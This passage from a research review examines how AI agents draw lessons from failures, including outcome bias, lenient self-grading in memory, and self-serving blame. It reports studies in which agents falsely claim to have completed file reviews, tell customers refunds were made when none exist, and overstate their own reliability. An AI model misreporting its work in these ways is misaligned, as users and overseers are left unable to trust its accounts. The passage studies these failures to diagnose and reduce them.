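As a remedy, Dixit and colleagues wrote a program that searches the log for failure signals, which in ALFWorld are commands that got the reply "Nothing happens" and commands that the agent kept repeating. The model then receives the list and must explain each failure in one sentence before it writes a new plan. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10.

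The 86% is a poor measure of the quality of the diagnoses, because the new prompt almost guarantees it. The prompt opens with the task, including the object, and instructs the model to name the exact objects from the log. Most of the 22 misses came from one task about a bar of soap, and the paper attributes those misses to the text matching. The drop in repetition is more informative, although a list of new failures after each attempt would also change the wording of the reflections.

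Success improved much less. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, including the two it could also solve with no memory. The third was to examine a mug with a desk lamp, the same instruction as in the run that Shinn and colleagues printed. The agent had been following a plan based on the wrong location for the lamp. After the software pointed out the command that had failed, the agent looked for another lamp and finished the task on its fourth attempt. This is how the remedy should work, but it happened on only one task.

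The result also suggests that pass-or-fail feedback is not the whole problem. The log that the model read before it reflected already contained every "Nothing happens", so the program added no new facts about the attempt and only drew attention to those lines. This fits the finding by Tyen and colleagues that models are better at using the location of an error than at finding it.

The same approach, listing the failed test and the type of error in the prompt, did no better on the four HumanEval problems with frozen memories. On one of these, the agent had earlier written nine nearly identical reflections about a search whose bounds it wasn't updating, and never identified the input that broke the program. With the new prompt, the agent again solved two of the four problems, but failed one it had solved before. The average repetition rate fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent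 solved two problems immediately and wrote no reflections for them, which the paper counts as a rate of zero. On the two problems where it did write reflections, the rate rose from 0.50 to 0.75 on one and to 1.00 on the other.

A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections, so by the paper's definition it never confabulated. But it solved only two of the 16 tasks, and its average repetition rate of 0.53 was still above the threshold for a frozen memory. In one task it wrote its reflections as numbered plans and then typed parts of the plans as commands, which the simulator didn't understand. In another task, after receiving the list of failed commands, it typed "check shelf 1 for book" instead of "go to shelf 1" and spent 47 steps on invalid commands. GPT-4o-mini is itself old and small by now, so these particular mistakes may no longer be common.

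The case for detailed feedback is stronger in DecompGym, where the audit's objections contained information the agents could not have found in their own logs.

### Isolating the cause

An agent can also look for better evidence before it stores a diagnosis. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) has a model read the same log several times and treat its first explanation as untested. On the second reading, the model judges every possible mistake separately. On the third, it has to quote evidence of whether a later step repaired each mistake and whether an unbroken chain of causes connects that mistake to the final failure. It may then change its answer only to an earlier cause, and only if it can quote the log in support. This rule discourages needless changes, but it also prevents a model that has blamed too early a step from correcting itself at that stage.

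Rereading the log cannot recover a fact it doesn't contain, such as the power being off in the lamp example. *CARE* (2026), a design for customer-service agents, also replays the failed case where possible, varying the model, its written instructions and its tools independently. If the same request succeeds once a broken tool works again, the tool was probably at fault, and a lesson to work around it would be a mistake.

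In the lamp example, the agent would type the same command from the kitchen and then from the desk, with everything else unchanged. Such tests are easy to run in a simulator that resets, but an agent that has sent a real customer the wrong refund can't send it again just to test a cause. When the cause remains uncertain, *CARE* keeps several possible causes or the label "unknown". Reflexion's prompt has no such option, and a model that must explain every failure will also make up causes for failures that were only bad luck.

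## Lessons drawn from chance

An agent can do everything right and still fail. For example, a booking request may get lost on its way to the shipping company even though the agent chose the best tool. If the agent then has to write a lesson from the failure, it may blame the tool and recommend a worse one.

### Good decisions with bad results

*Outcome bias* means judging a decision by its result when the result has no bearing on whether the decision was sound. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, had 20 students rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the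 same odds both times. When the researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias too.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart cases with 692 people. Each person read only one version, so they couldn't copy an earlier answer. The effect of the outcome was larger than in 1988 and appeared even among people who said outcomes shouldn't count.

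Results can still be good evidence about what to do next. Baron and Hershey explain this with decks of cards. Drawing a black card and putting it back gives you evidence about the deck if you don't know what's in it, but not if it's an ordinary deck, because you already know that half the cards are black.

Similar reasoning applies to tools. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a new tool and considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. One failure should lower its estimate from 50% to 33%. But if the tool, here called Ulvar, has already succeeded in 210 of 240 runs, one more failure lowers its success rate only from 87.5% to 87.1%. If the alternative, Calder, has succeeded in 145 of 240 runs, or 60%, the agent should stay with Ulvar even after that failure.

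A lesson written after that failure can therefore describe the event accurately and still be a bad rule. Ulvar did lose the booking, but following the lesson "Use Calder instead" would cause about 27 extra failures in every 100 bookings.

### An experiment with assigned luck

Ulvar and Calder come from *Lessons from Luck*, in which Nakayashiki tested whether models write such rules and then follow them. The experiment used 256 invented worlds and 11 models.

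1. Each world has a routine task, such as sending invoices, and two tools that cost the same. A log covers the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool. The better tool succeeded 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%, and no single further result could change which was better.
2. A scripted agent reads the log, picks a tool and runs it. Every world has four versions of this run, since the agent may pick either tool and the tool may succeed or fail. All the failures are passing errors, such as a service being temporarily unavailable.
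3. A model reads one of these runs and writes a lesson, using the instructions from ReasoningBank, which has one set for successes and another for failures.
4. A fresh session of the same model sees the log, the result of the last run and one stored note. It then names the tool it would call first on the next run.

The note gave either the lesson from that run or the lesson from the opposite result. For comparison, in other sessions the agent read an irrelevant fact or a bare order to use the worse tool. The agent also had the log in every session, so it could check the lesson against hundreds of earlier runs. Agents in ordinary use often can't do this.

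The experiment produced 90,084 usable answers. Nakayashiki registered the analysis before collecting them, so the main comparison can't have been chosen to fit the results. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models tested, did much of the design and analysis. This could be a conflict of interest, but the answers were scored by a fixed rule, and the full records are public.

### What the lesson added

The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool for the next run, averaged over all 11.

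| Last run | With the lesson from that run | With an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool failed | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Worse tool succeeded | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.1% |

News of a failure might put a model off the better tool even without a lesson. To allow for this, Nakayashiki compared how much the last result mattered with the lesson and with the irrelevant note:

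$$(11.6 - 0.1) - (0.4 - 0.1) = 11.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 9.7 to 12.6 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The failure alone had little effect, since models that read the irrelevant note almost always stayed with the better tool.

The lesson alone also had little effect. When models read the same lesson alongside news that the better tool had just succeeded, they chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. A lesson like this might stay in memory without doing harm until the better tool next fails. The experiment can't show whether the advice itself changed the models' choices or whether a second mention of the failure would have been enough, because the models never read a note that only reported the failure.

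Lucky successes had almost no effect. For cases where the worse tool happened to work, the same calculation gives (0.4 − 0.0) − (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.2 points. Nakayashiki suggests that the instructions may explain the difference, because the instructions for failures imply that something needs to change. After a success with the worse tool, a model has to argue against the log to recommend that tool. The scripts may also have contributed, since in them the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for the worse one.

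The effect was 4.2 points in the half of the worlds where the log stated that failures were independent, one-off events, and 18.1 points in the other half. Without that statement, a failure could reasonably suggest a lasting fault in the better tool, so some of the switches are hard to call mistakes. But models given the irrelevant note had the same evidence of a fault and rarely switched.

The measured harm is modest. If an agent picked Calder over Ulvar 11.6% of the time, it would lose about three bookings per 100 runs that follow a failure. However, in each session the agent read one lesson, once, and named a tool without running it. In a working agent, lessons pile up and affect the runs that produce later lessons. That could make the harm larger, or smaller if later lessons correct earlier ones.

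### A sound lesson and a misleading one

The effect varied widely between models. It was zero for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and 35.2 points for Qwen 3.8 Max. Each model read only lessons it had written, so the results don't show whether the better models wrote sounder lessons or were better at ignoring bad ones.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote at least one sound lesson, after the failure with Ulvar. It noted that "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised staying with the tool that had the better record. It also drew a useful lesson unrelated to the choice of tool. It pointed out that the error reported only a missing confirmation, so the booking might have gone through, and advised checking before anyone booked again.

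Grok 4.7 drew a worse conclusion from a similar failure. In a task to build a piece of software, the better tool, Verran, had succeeded in 155 of 180 runs, compared with 119 of 180 for Kestle. According to the task log, failures were independent, so these runs were excellent evidence about the next one. Verran then failed because the machine running the job went out of service. In its lesson, Grok recommended switching tools after such errors and added that "Historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check." In the next session, Grok read this lesson and chose Kestle. When it read the irrelevant note instead, it chose Verran and cited the success rates.

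A fairly sensible lesson can also lead to a bad choice. After a failed backup, Qwen 3.8 Max advised trying the other tool in the same run if the task still allowed it. This is reasonable when the first tool can't be retried, because even a tool that works half the time is better than giving up. But in the next session, the model applied the advice to a new run, where both tools were available, and started with the worse one. Nakayashiki didn't count how many of the bad choices came from bad lessons and how many from misapplied ones.

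A model that resists planted instructions can still be swayed by lessons it has drawn from chance, so testing only with planted instructions can miss the problem. When the note simply ordered the model to use the worse tool, Kimi K3 never obeyed in 1,024 answers, and Grok 4.7 named the worse tool only four times. Yet their own lessons shifted their choices by 12.5 and 10.5 points, respectively.

### Two changes to the instructions

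Nakayashiki also tried two other ways of asking for a lesson. One kept ReasoningBank's instructions and added a three-sentence note telling the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, not to treat a single outcome as proof either way, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. The other replaced the separate instructions for successes and failures with a single set, and told the model to say so if nothing needed to change.

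The table shows how often models chose the worse tool after the better one had failed.

| Model | Original instructions | With the added note | One set for both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
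| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

The single set did better on average, but it combined two changes, so the improvement could have come from the neutral wording, the option to change nothing, or both. Neither version clearly helped Mistral Large 4. Even with the added note, one of its lessons was to treat a temporary database error as a signal to switch tools immediately.

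A developer should be careful about adopting either version on this evidence alone. Every failure in the experiment was temporary, so none justified giving up the better tool. If a tool had really broken, the same instructions might have stopped the model from writing a lesson it needed.

### Fixes for failures that never happened

Instructions that presuppose a failure can lead a model to report one even when nothing has failed. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that improve the software around an agent by adding guards, which block or repair faulty actions. The models read logs of a simple board game and chose guards from a menu. One guard blocked violations of an unnamed "special rule". In the main test, no such violation could occur, and the log marked every move as legal.

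The instructions nevertheless described the logs as failing games and called for guards to remove the failures. In 60 runs where the moves had no noticeable pattern, the models never added the special-rule guard. In another 60, where some games happened to include a repeated square, they added it 15 times, often explaining that the repeated moves probably broke a rule. This game had no rule about repetition, though real board games do. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, so the habit was far from universal.

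Wang and colleagues found three changes that each reduced the number of cases to zero. The first was to ask only for guards that the games warranted. The second was to add a sentence stating that the list of rules was complete. The third was to use a pattern, such as moves that kept landing in the corners, that didn't resemble any familiar rule. In a separate test with real violations, the models added the guard in all 60 runs, so they hadn't simply become reluctant to act.

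Neutral wording was less effective when the models worked in several rounds and could add guards but never remove them. By the fourth round, 11 of 60 runs had acquired the needless guard, even though the prompt reported a perfect score and no longer mentioned failures. When each new guard had to prevent a confirmed failure, none of the 60 runs acquired the needless one, and the requirement excluded no useful guards.

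The needless guard blocked no legal moves, so it did less harm than a lesson that leads an agent to choose a worse tool. The cases also differ because Nakayashiki's models saw a real failure, although there was no fault behind it. Still, both experiments suggest that developers should let a model answer that nothing needs fixing.

### When to give up on a tool

Sometimes one failure is a good reason to switch. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, work this out for a puzzle in which a key normally opens a chest 80% of the time. Occasionally the lock has changed, and then the key never works but a hammer always does. If the lock has changed with probability ν before the first try, the probability after k failures of the key is

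$$p(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

where 0.2 is the chance that the key fails through bad luck. The hammer works with probability p, and the key with probability 0.8(1 − p), so the hammer becomes the better choice once p exceeds about 0.44. If 5% of locks change, p is 21% after one failure and 57% after two, so the player should try the key twice. If 30% of locks change, p reaches 68% after one failure, and the player should switch at once.

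Language models can learn this kind of judgement. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small models on millions of games by a player that followed the formula. When 5% of locks changed, the models gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two, almost exactly matching the formula.

By the same reasoning, switching to Calder after one failure makes sense only if the agent already thought there was at least a 5% chance that Ulvar had broken down before that run. This assumes that a broken tool stays broken until someone repairs it and that Calder still works 60% of the time. At that rate, there would have been about 12 breakdowns in the 240 logged runs, which is hard to reconcile with a log described in the prompt as "stable for months". If Calder worked 85% of the time, though, a prior chance of less than half a percent would be enough, because the agent would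 lose so little by switching.

The error message can matter more than the number of failures. "Temporarily unavailable" suggests trying again later, whereas a message that a function no longer exists is a good reason to stop calling it after one attempt. Agents don't always make use of this difference. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes tests in which agents switched to another tool after 57% of failures and retried after 21%. In the traces that the researchers examined, no agent worked out whether an error was permanent or temporary. (One of the three agent frameworks made most of the calls, so the percentages mainly describe that one.)

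Switching for one run is also a much smaller commitment than storing a rule. An agent that tries Calder tomorrow can return to Ulvar the day after. If it stores "Use Calder", it may stop collecting the evidence that would show the rule was wrong. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) describes this feedback problem for false patterns in agents' memories generally.

An agent could instead test a rule before storing it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that adds each new lesson temporarily and compares the agent's results with and without it. The test tasks include some where the lesson should help, some that only look similar, and some that the agent could already solve. If the lesson helps in some situations and does harm in others, the software can narrow when it applies and test it again. That might have helped with Qwen's backup advice, which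 made sense only within a single run. In the paper's experiments, 3.6% of the lessons that passed were still harmful.

Chance can affect these tests too. If an agent tried Ulvar and Calder once each, there would be about an 8% chance that Calder succeeded and Ulvar failed. Repeating the comparison makes such a misleading result less likely, but it takes more runs, and an agent can't always make a real booking twice.

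## Self-flattering conclusions: when the agent grades its own work

An agent that gives up a reliable tool after one unlucky failure judges its own decision too harshly, but agents can also judge themselves too kindly. Suppose the agent in the simulated house types "use lamp" from the doorway and reads "Nothing happens." It might wrongly note that it completed the task. It might admit the failure but blame something outside itself by writing "The simulator is faulty". Or it might store an overly favourable belief about itself, such as "I always check where I'm standing".

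The evidence is strongest that agents mark their own wrong answers as right. Researchers have measured how often this happens and tested how it affects agents that rely on their memory. The evidence that models blame outside causes for their failures comes mostly from one set of invented cases, and some results suggest the opposite. Several studies have found that models describe themselves or their work too favourably, but none examined beliefs that an agent had stored in memory.

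None of this requires a motive. A student who misremembers a formula gets the answer wrong, then misses the error because he checks his work with the same formula. A model reviews its own answer with the same weights that produced it, so it can overlook an error for the same reason. It may also blame circumstances because people often do so in the text it learned from, or sound too sure of its work because its training rewarded confident reports.

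### Self-grades and leniency

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that save each task with their answer and a grade. When a similar task comes up, the software retrieves some of these memories and shows them to the agent as examples. Outside a benchmark, nobody supplies the correct answer, so the agent has to grade its own answers.

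For each memory, r is the self-grade (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and U is the true value, which the agent doesn't know. The bias is the difference between them:

$$b = r - U$$

A grade has a bias of 1 if the agent marks a wrong answer as right, and a bias of 0 if the grade is accurate. Across all its grades, the agent's *leniency* is the probability that it marks a wrong answer as right, and its *sensitivity* is the probability that it marks a right answer as right.

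On factual questions, leniency was 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 54% for GPT-5.4-mini and 41% for the larger GPT-5.4, so the problem isn't limited to one company's models or to small ones. The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers didn't establish the correct answers in the same way for all of them.

How many errors the agent ends up trusting also depends on how often it is wrong in the first place. In one collection of 300 memories, Claude Haiku 4.5 had marked 144 answers as right, and only 15 of them were. (This implies a leniency of at least 45%, so the 31% presumably comes from a different set of questions.)

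Asadolahi and colleagues use the term "Echo Gap" for what happens when an agent reuses wrong memories it has overrated. If the software ranks memories by grade, it retrieves a wrong answer more often once the agent has marked that answer as right. If the software ranks them only by similarity to the new task, the agent may still copy a wrong answer more readily when the answer has a good grade beside it. Either way, the copied mistake becomes a new memory, which the agent grades just as leniently.

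### Why stronger judges repaired so little

An obvious remedy is to have a better model check the grades. Asadolahi and colleagues tried this on the 300 memories with several judges, using the same rule each time to lower the grades a judge doubted. They then measured the correlation between the stored grades and the truth, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

| Who or what checked the grades | Judge's scores and the truth | Judge's errors and the self-grade's bias | Stored grades and the truth, after correction |
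|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 0.22 |
| The same model, sampled repeatedly | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| A check against retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

A short calculation explains why shared errors matter. Let V be the judge's score for a memory, so that its error is ν = V − U. If the software moves the stored grade a fraction α of the way towards V, the new bias is

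$$b' = (1-\alpha)\,b + \alpha\,\nu$$

If the judge makes the same mistakes as the agent, then ν = b, and the new bias equals the old one for every value of α. A judge can remove the bias only if its errors differ from the agent's and its judgments track the truth at least somewhat. One check had the same model answer each question repeatedly. Its errors were almost unrelated to the original bias, but its results barely tracked the truth, so it helped little.

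A panel of judges has the same weakness. Averaging their verdicts cancels errors in opposite directions but leaves the errors they share. The errors of the two strongest judges had a correlation of 0.69, and even when all three judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time.

The check against retrieved evidence worked because it used information from outside the models. It lowered the grades of 123 of the 144 trusted memories and left all 15 correct ones unchanged. That left 21 trusted memories and raised the correct share from 10% to 71%. Lowering 123 grades at random made the collection worse, so pruning alone does not explain the improvement.

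However, looking up the answer to a factual question is close to having an answer key. Many agents work on tasks that have no such source, such as deciding how to reorganize a company's code, and the result doesn't show how well independent checks would work on those tasks.

### How wrong memories can produce more wrong memories

Asadolahi and colleagues also built a simple mathematical model of the loop. Let p be the share of trusted memories that are wrong. The agent's error rate on new tasks is

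$$e = e_0 + kp$$

Here e₀ is the error rate when every trusted memory is right, and k is the strength of the effect that wrong memories have on later answers. With leniency ℓ and sensitivity s, the agent trusts a fraction eℓ of its new answers wrongly and a fraction (1 − e)s rightly. The wrong share of the newly trusted memories is therefore

$$q(p) = \frac{e\ell}{e\ell + (1-e)s}$$

As new memories accumulate, p moves towards q(p). It stops changing at the fixed point, where p = q(p).

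As an illustration, we can use e₀ = 0.30, k = 0.38, ℓ = 0.41 and s = 0.90. These numbers don't describe any one agent, since the leniency ℓ comes from GPT-5.4's factual answers and the values of k and s come from a test with databases. Without feedback, the agent gets 30 of every 100 tasks wrong and marks 12.3 of those as right, along with 63 of the 70 it gets right. About 16% of the answers it marks as right are therefore wrong (12.3/75.3).

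With feedback, those wrong memories raise the error rate, which raises the wrong share again.

| Round | Error rate | Wrong share of newly trusted memories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 16.3% |
| 2 | 36.2% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| 4 | 38.2% | 22.0% |
| Fixed point | 38.4% | 22.1% |

Putting the numbers into p = q(p) gives the same answer directly:

$$0.1862\,p^2 - 0.5972\,p + 0.123 = 0, \qquad p \approx 0.221$$

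(The equation's other solution is greater than 1, which is impossible for a share.)

Each increase is smaller than the last, so the errors level off at 22%. With a much larger k, errors eventually take over the whole memory in the model. With a leniency of zero, the agent never trusts a wrong answer, so p stays at zero however large k is. A grader that accepts right and wrong answers equally often would leave the agent with a wrong share of 0.30/(1 − 0.38), or 48%.

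Telling the grader to be strict may not fix the problem, because only the ratio of leniency to sensitivity matters in the formula for q(p). If stricter instructions halve both, the agent saves half as many memories as trusted, but the same share of them are wrong.

The model makes the strong assumptions that e₀, k, ℓ and s are constant and the same for every task, that the error rate rises linearly with p, and that nobody corrects old grades. It also assumes that only the overall share of wrong memories matters, although a real agent reads only a few memories at a time and a wrong memory about one database may do no harm in another.

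### The text-to-SQL test

Asadolahi and colleagues then tested a complete agent on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions about real databases. The agent had to write a query for each question in SQL, the standard database language, and a query counted as correct if it returned the same result as the reference query. Before each question, the agent read the four most similar earlier questions, along with the queries it had written for them and the grades it had given those queries. It graded even more leniently here, marking 76% of its wrong queries as right.

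To correct the grades, the software looked for three warning signs that don't require the right answer:

- The query produced an error, ran out of time, or gave different results when the software ran it twice.
- The result was empty although the question called for an answer.
- The query searched for a name or other specific text that wasn't in the question, which suggested that the agent had copied it from an earlier task.

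When a query showed any of these signs, the software changed the query's stored grade to "wrong". About 90% of the queries it flagged were wrong, compared with 46% of all queries. It missed many other wrong queries, but those misses left the agent no worse off than before.

Averaged over two task orders, the agent answered 52.4% of the questions correctly without memory, 54.0% with memory based on its own flattering grades, and 56.9% with memory based on corrected grades. Memory added about 25 correct answers with the flattering grades and about 69 with the corrected ones. Correcting the grades added 1.9 points in one order and 3.9 in the other, and both gains were statistically significant.

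The evidence that errors in memory led to more errors is weaker. Asadolahi and colleagues estimated k by comparing questions. The agent got 32% of questions wrong when none of the memories it read were wrong answers marked as right, and 61% wrong when all of them were. But similar questions are often hard for the same reason, such as confusing column names in one database, so an agent without memory might also fail more often on questions similar to those it had already failed. The pattern held within each difficulty level (simple, moderate and challenging), but this only partly answers the objection.

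With the values they measured, the mathematical model predicts that 45% of the trusted memories will be wrong, or 28% without feedback. The actual share was 42%, which they take as confirmation that errors compound. However, the 28% assumes that an agent free of feedback would get only 32% of the questions wrong, and the agent without memory got 47.6% wrong. If the same grader had marked that agent's answers with the same leniency and sensitivity, the wrong share of the accepted ones would have been

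$$\frac{0.476 \times 0.76}{0.476 \times 0.76 + 0.524 \times 0.90} \approx 0.43$$

A lenient grader and a fairly inaccurate agent are therefore enough to explain the 42%. The rise in accuracy after the correction is better evidence that flattering grades do harm.

### Overconfidence in anyone's work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that models overestimated the chance that their own finished changes to a program would work. The changes came from 100 difficult programming tasks, and a separate session of the same model judged each one. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, when the true success rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% when the true rate was 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% when it was 27%.

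When the researchers had models from different companies judge each other's work, GPT rated its own changes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's higher, by 19 points. Both were overconfident regardless of which model had written the code. Most of the error seems to come from accepting code that looks plausible. Authorship can still matter, though. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in one of their own earlier turns in the conversation, although simply telling them they had written it made little difference.

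Kaddour and colleagues also told the judges to look for bugs before giving an estimate. GPT's estimates fell by 12 points for changes that failed and by 11 for changes that worked, so it became stricter without getting better at telling them apart. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for the failures, but these differences weren't statistically significant.

Models can also be too pessimistic. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged attempts three quarters of the way through, it gave them an average 17% chance of success, but 27% succeeded. Its estimates were nearly useless for telling which attempts would succeed, since they were about as low for those that did as for those that failed.

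### Blaming circumstances

In psychology, actor-observer asymmetry is the tendency to explain our own failures by the situation and other people's by their character. A driver who arrives late blames the traffic, while the person waiting thinks the driver is careless. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models do something similar.

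GPT-5.1 invented 200 failures with no definite cause. In one, an agent is asked to "clean up the code" and deletes imports and functions that nothing seems to use. The request was vague, but the agent could also have asked for clarification. Each model read the log of a failure twice. One prompt described the actions in the log as the model's own, and the other cast the model as a reviewer of another agent's work. Both times, the model had to choose whether the main cause was the agent or something outside it.

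The table shows the results for three of the six models, with 100 cases in each row.

| Model and type of case | Blamed outside causes only as the actor | Blamed outside causes only as the reviewer | Blamed the agent both times | Blamed outside causes both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, user and agent | 5 | 1 | 94 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1, two agents | 23 | 3 | 42 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, user and agent | 13 | 2 | 83 | 2 |
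| DeepSeek-V3.2, two agents | 31 | 8 | 31 | 30 |
| Qwen3-4B, user and agent | 29 | 4 | 51 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B, two agents | 29 | 3 | 32 | 36 |

All six models changed their answers in the self-serving direction more often than in the opposite direction. When GPT-5.1 judged failures between two agents, it blamed outside causes 55 times as the actor and 35 times as the reviewer.

This could affect what an agent learns. As the actor, it might conclude from the deleted code that users should state their requests clearly, which it can't control. A reviewer might write "Ask before deleting functions", which the agent can use next time. Li and colleagues didn't have the models write lessons, though, so we don't yet know whether the difference carries over to lessons.

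The invented cases have no true cause, so they also can't show which judgement was mistaken. The actor may have judged its own work too leniently, or the reviewer role may have encouraged the model to find fault. A third prompt that asked about the log without assigning a role would help separate these explanations. The forced choice also limits the results, since "both" would often have been the sensible answer.

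Li and colleagues then used questions about financial reports and databases, where they could check whether the agent had received the information it needed. They prompted the models to act as a defensive executor or a critical reviewer, so the results don't show what models do unprompted. The results also suggest that training can help. The researchers trained a small model to write down its first explanation, argue against it and then decide, and rewarded it for naming the true cause. On the financial questions, the share of cases in which it blamed outside causes as the executor but not as the reviewer fell from 22.7% to 5.4%, and its accuracy in naming the cause rose from 50.0% to 71.2%.

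Other results suggest that models often blame themselves too much. When the other party was a human user, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent from both points of view in 94 of 100 cases, even though it had written those cases so that either side could be at fault. Models also blamed themselves too much in the lessons that led them to drop a sound choice after bad luck. Nakayashiki also cites a 2025 study by Kumaran and colleagues in which models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their earlier answers. An agent may therefore blame itself too little or too much in its lessons, depending on whom else it could blame and how the instructions ask for an explanation.

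### Reports of success compared with the log

When an agent describes its work in its final message to the user, researchers can check that description against the log. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service. They counted a file as read if the model had received even one line found only in that file.

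In 67.9% of 1,140 review runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In these runs, it explicitly claimed a complete review 52.8% of the time, didn't mention the gap 27.5% of the time, and admitted it only 19.6% of the time. The share of incomplete reviews in which the agent either claimed completeness or didn't mention the gap ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Such false claims could harm users, since agents that made them missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file.

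The comparison requires no guess about what the agent intended. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of finished work, because a grader who sees only the final report can't tell whether the agent completed the review. They didn't test this explanation. They made the five review tasks demanding after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so false claims are probably less common in everyday use.

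Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied simulated customer service, where an agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database shows no refund. Such false claims made up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. This check may explain the difference, but only one set of tasks allowed it, so other features of telecom work could also be the reason. Across all three sets of tasks, agents openly acknowledged 44% of their failures.

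Other language models were poor at spotting the false claims. Given one false and one genuine claim of success, the best judge rated the false one as more suspicious about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple program that learned from word patterns reached about 83%. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as proof, and their best result came after Advani removed that message. A reflection step that relies on the agent's closing message is likely to have the same weakness.

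### Descriptions of the self

Most higher-level beliefs about an agent are harder to check than a claim to have read a file. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested such beliefs in *Strangers to Themselves* by asking models to predict how often they would do certain things, such as abandon a correct answer when a user objects, and then measuring how often they did. On the six of nine test sets that measured harmful behaviour, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for "capable AI agents in general". On a knowledge test, they predicted higher scores for themselves than for such agents.

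The models' predictions for themselves were also too low, by 19 points on average, and had almost no correlation (0.04) with the particular model's behaviour across situations. Blandfort and Pawar think that models describe AI assistants in general, as their training text portrays them, and add a favourable slant when the question is about "you". They compared answers about "you" with answers about AI agents in general only after seeing the results, so that comparison needs to be repeated. They also can't fully rule out that some models knew how they would behave and misreported it.

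*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) found a similar gap for altruism. The 24 models it tested averaged 77.5% on a questionnaire about their own altruism, but they made the altruistic choice 65.6% of the time on average. Eighteen models clearly overstated their altruism, and one understated it. The size of the gap is uncertain because a questionnaire score and a share of choices aren't quite the same quantity.

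Some self-descriptions are too modest. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Qwen 3.5 described itself as about average in responsiveness, while human raters placed it among the most responsive of the nine models they judged. Claude Opus 4.6 erred the other way, describing itself as the least guarded of the nine, although the raters found it slightly more guarded than average. The characters in MicroVerse often warned themselves about self-deception.

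An agent with a memory has a record of its past behaviour, which most of these models lacked. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own measured results from other situations, the correlation between prediction and behaviour rose from 0.04 to 0.19. A separate model that read the same results did better, at 0.28. If the same holds for stored beliefs, a developer who wants an accurate description of an agent should have a different model write it from the record.

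## Damage from repeated rewriting, and keeping the evidence

A lesson can be sound when the agent writes it and become wrong later. Many agents consolidate their lessons as new records come in, using a model to merge, shorten and generalize the old ones. Each rewrite can drop a detail that a lesson depended on, even if every record behind that lesson is correct.

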